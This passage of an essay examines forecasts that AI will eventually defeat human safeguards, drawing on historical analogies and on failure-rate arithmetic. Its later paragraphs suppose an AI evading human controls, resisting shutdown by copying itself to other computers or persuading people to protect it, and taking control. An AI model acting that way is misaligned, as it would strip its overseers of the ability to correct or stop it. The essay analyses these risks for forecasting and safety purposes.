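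Secrecy makes preventive attacks more likely. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs on states that try to gain power by building weapons. If rivals can see exactly what a state is building, the state doesn't start, because it knows they would attack before it finished. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the state is doing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that turned out to have ended years earlier. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what is running inside it, so without inspections a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

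### Which of the usual failures apply

The forecast of an eventual AI advantage can be checked for five weaknesses found in earlier forecasts. The clearest is its poorly defined outcome. Nobody could say exactly when "superhuman AI" or "adequate safeguards" had arrived, and a loss of control might not have a date. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies sensibly handing over one decision after another until they depend on the AI too much to switch it off. A forecaster could avoid some of this vagueness by predicting, for example, that by 2040 an AI system will keep running for a month while the governments of the United States and China both try to shut it down.

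Only some parts of the claim need a deadline. "Such an AI would win" is conditional and doesn't need one, just as an engineer can say that a bridge would collapse under a certain load without predicting when a lorry that heavy will cross it. "Someone will build it" does need one, because otherwise people can treat every decade without such an AI as mere delay. "It will come before the safeguards" needs either two dates or a reason why the order is fixed.

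People can still check some implications of the conditional part early. If it is right, AI systems should get better at evading human controls as they become more capable in general. If several generations of AI were much more capable but no better at this, even when testers encouraged them to try, that would be strong evidence against it. If an AI evaded a company's controls, that would be only weak evidence that an AI could defeat a government.

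Both sides use examples that leave out forgotten failures. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés began that conquest with about 500 men, but he also had many thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic helped him. Fewer people remember Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, only four of whom reached Mexico alive. People who dismiss warnings about AI can point to a long list of failed promises by its inventors, but they also have to count the sceptics' failures, such as the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave AI of winning an olympiad gold medal. Nobody seems to have made a complete list of past forecasts that a new technology would give its owner control over everyone else. Such a list would provide a base rate, though perhaps not a very relevant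 one, since none of those technologies could make its own plans.

The possibility that the outcome will be reversed is less of a problem here than in most of the earlier cases. Supersonic airliners entered service and were later withdrawn, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949. But if an AI killed everyone or took complete control, humanity would have no second chance. A company or country can still lose its lead before that final outcome.

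Safeguards, by contrast, have to keep working every year. If they have a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that they fail within 50 years is about 40%, and they will almost certainly fail eventually. This is the best argument for thinking that the AI's advantage will eventually decide the contest, whoever wins the first race. But it depends on the yearly risk staying constant. If that risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that the safeguards ever fail is only about 14%. Developers could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how often their controls fail and whether the rate falls as the systems they control get stronger.

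The most important weakness is that other people may react, because the claim is about a contest. Governments could ban the most dangerous research, sabotage one another's projects or fund much more work on safeguards, and each of these would change the chance that the AI comes first. Christiano warns against assuming that they will, since people often fail at much simpler tasks. The AI might also react, by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to protect it, which makes it harder to stop than a flood or a software bug. Early signs of an effective human reaction would be a leading developer halting a project because of a safety test, and its closest rivals halting theirs instead of using the time to catch up.
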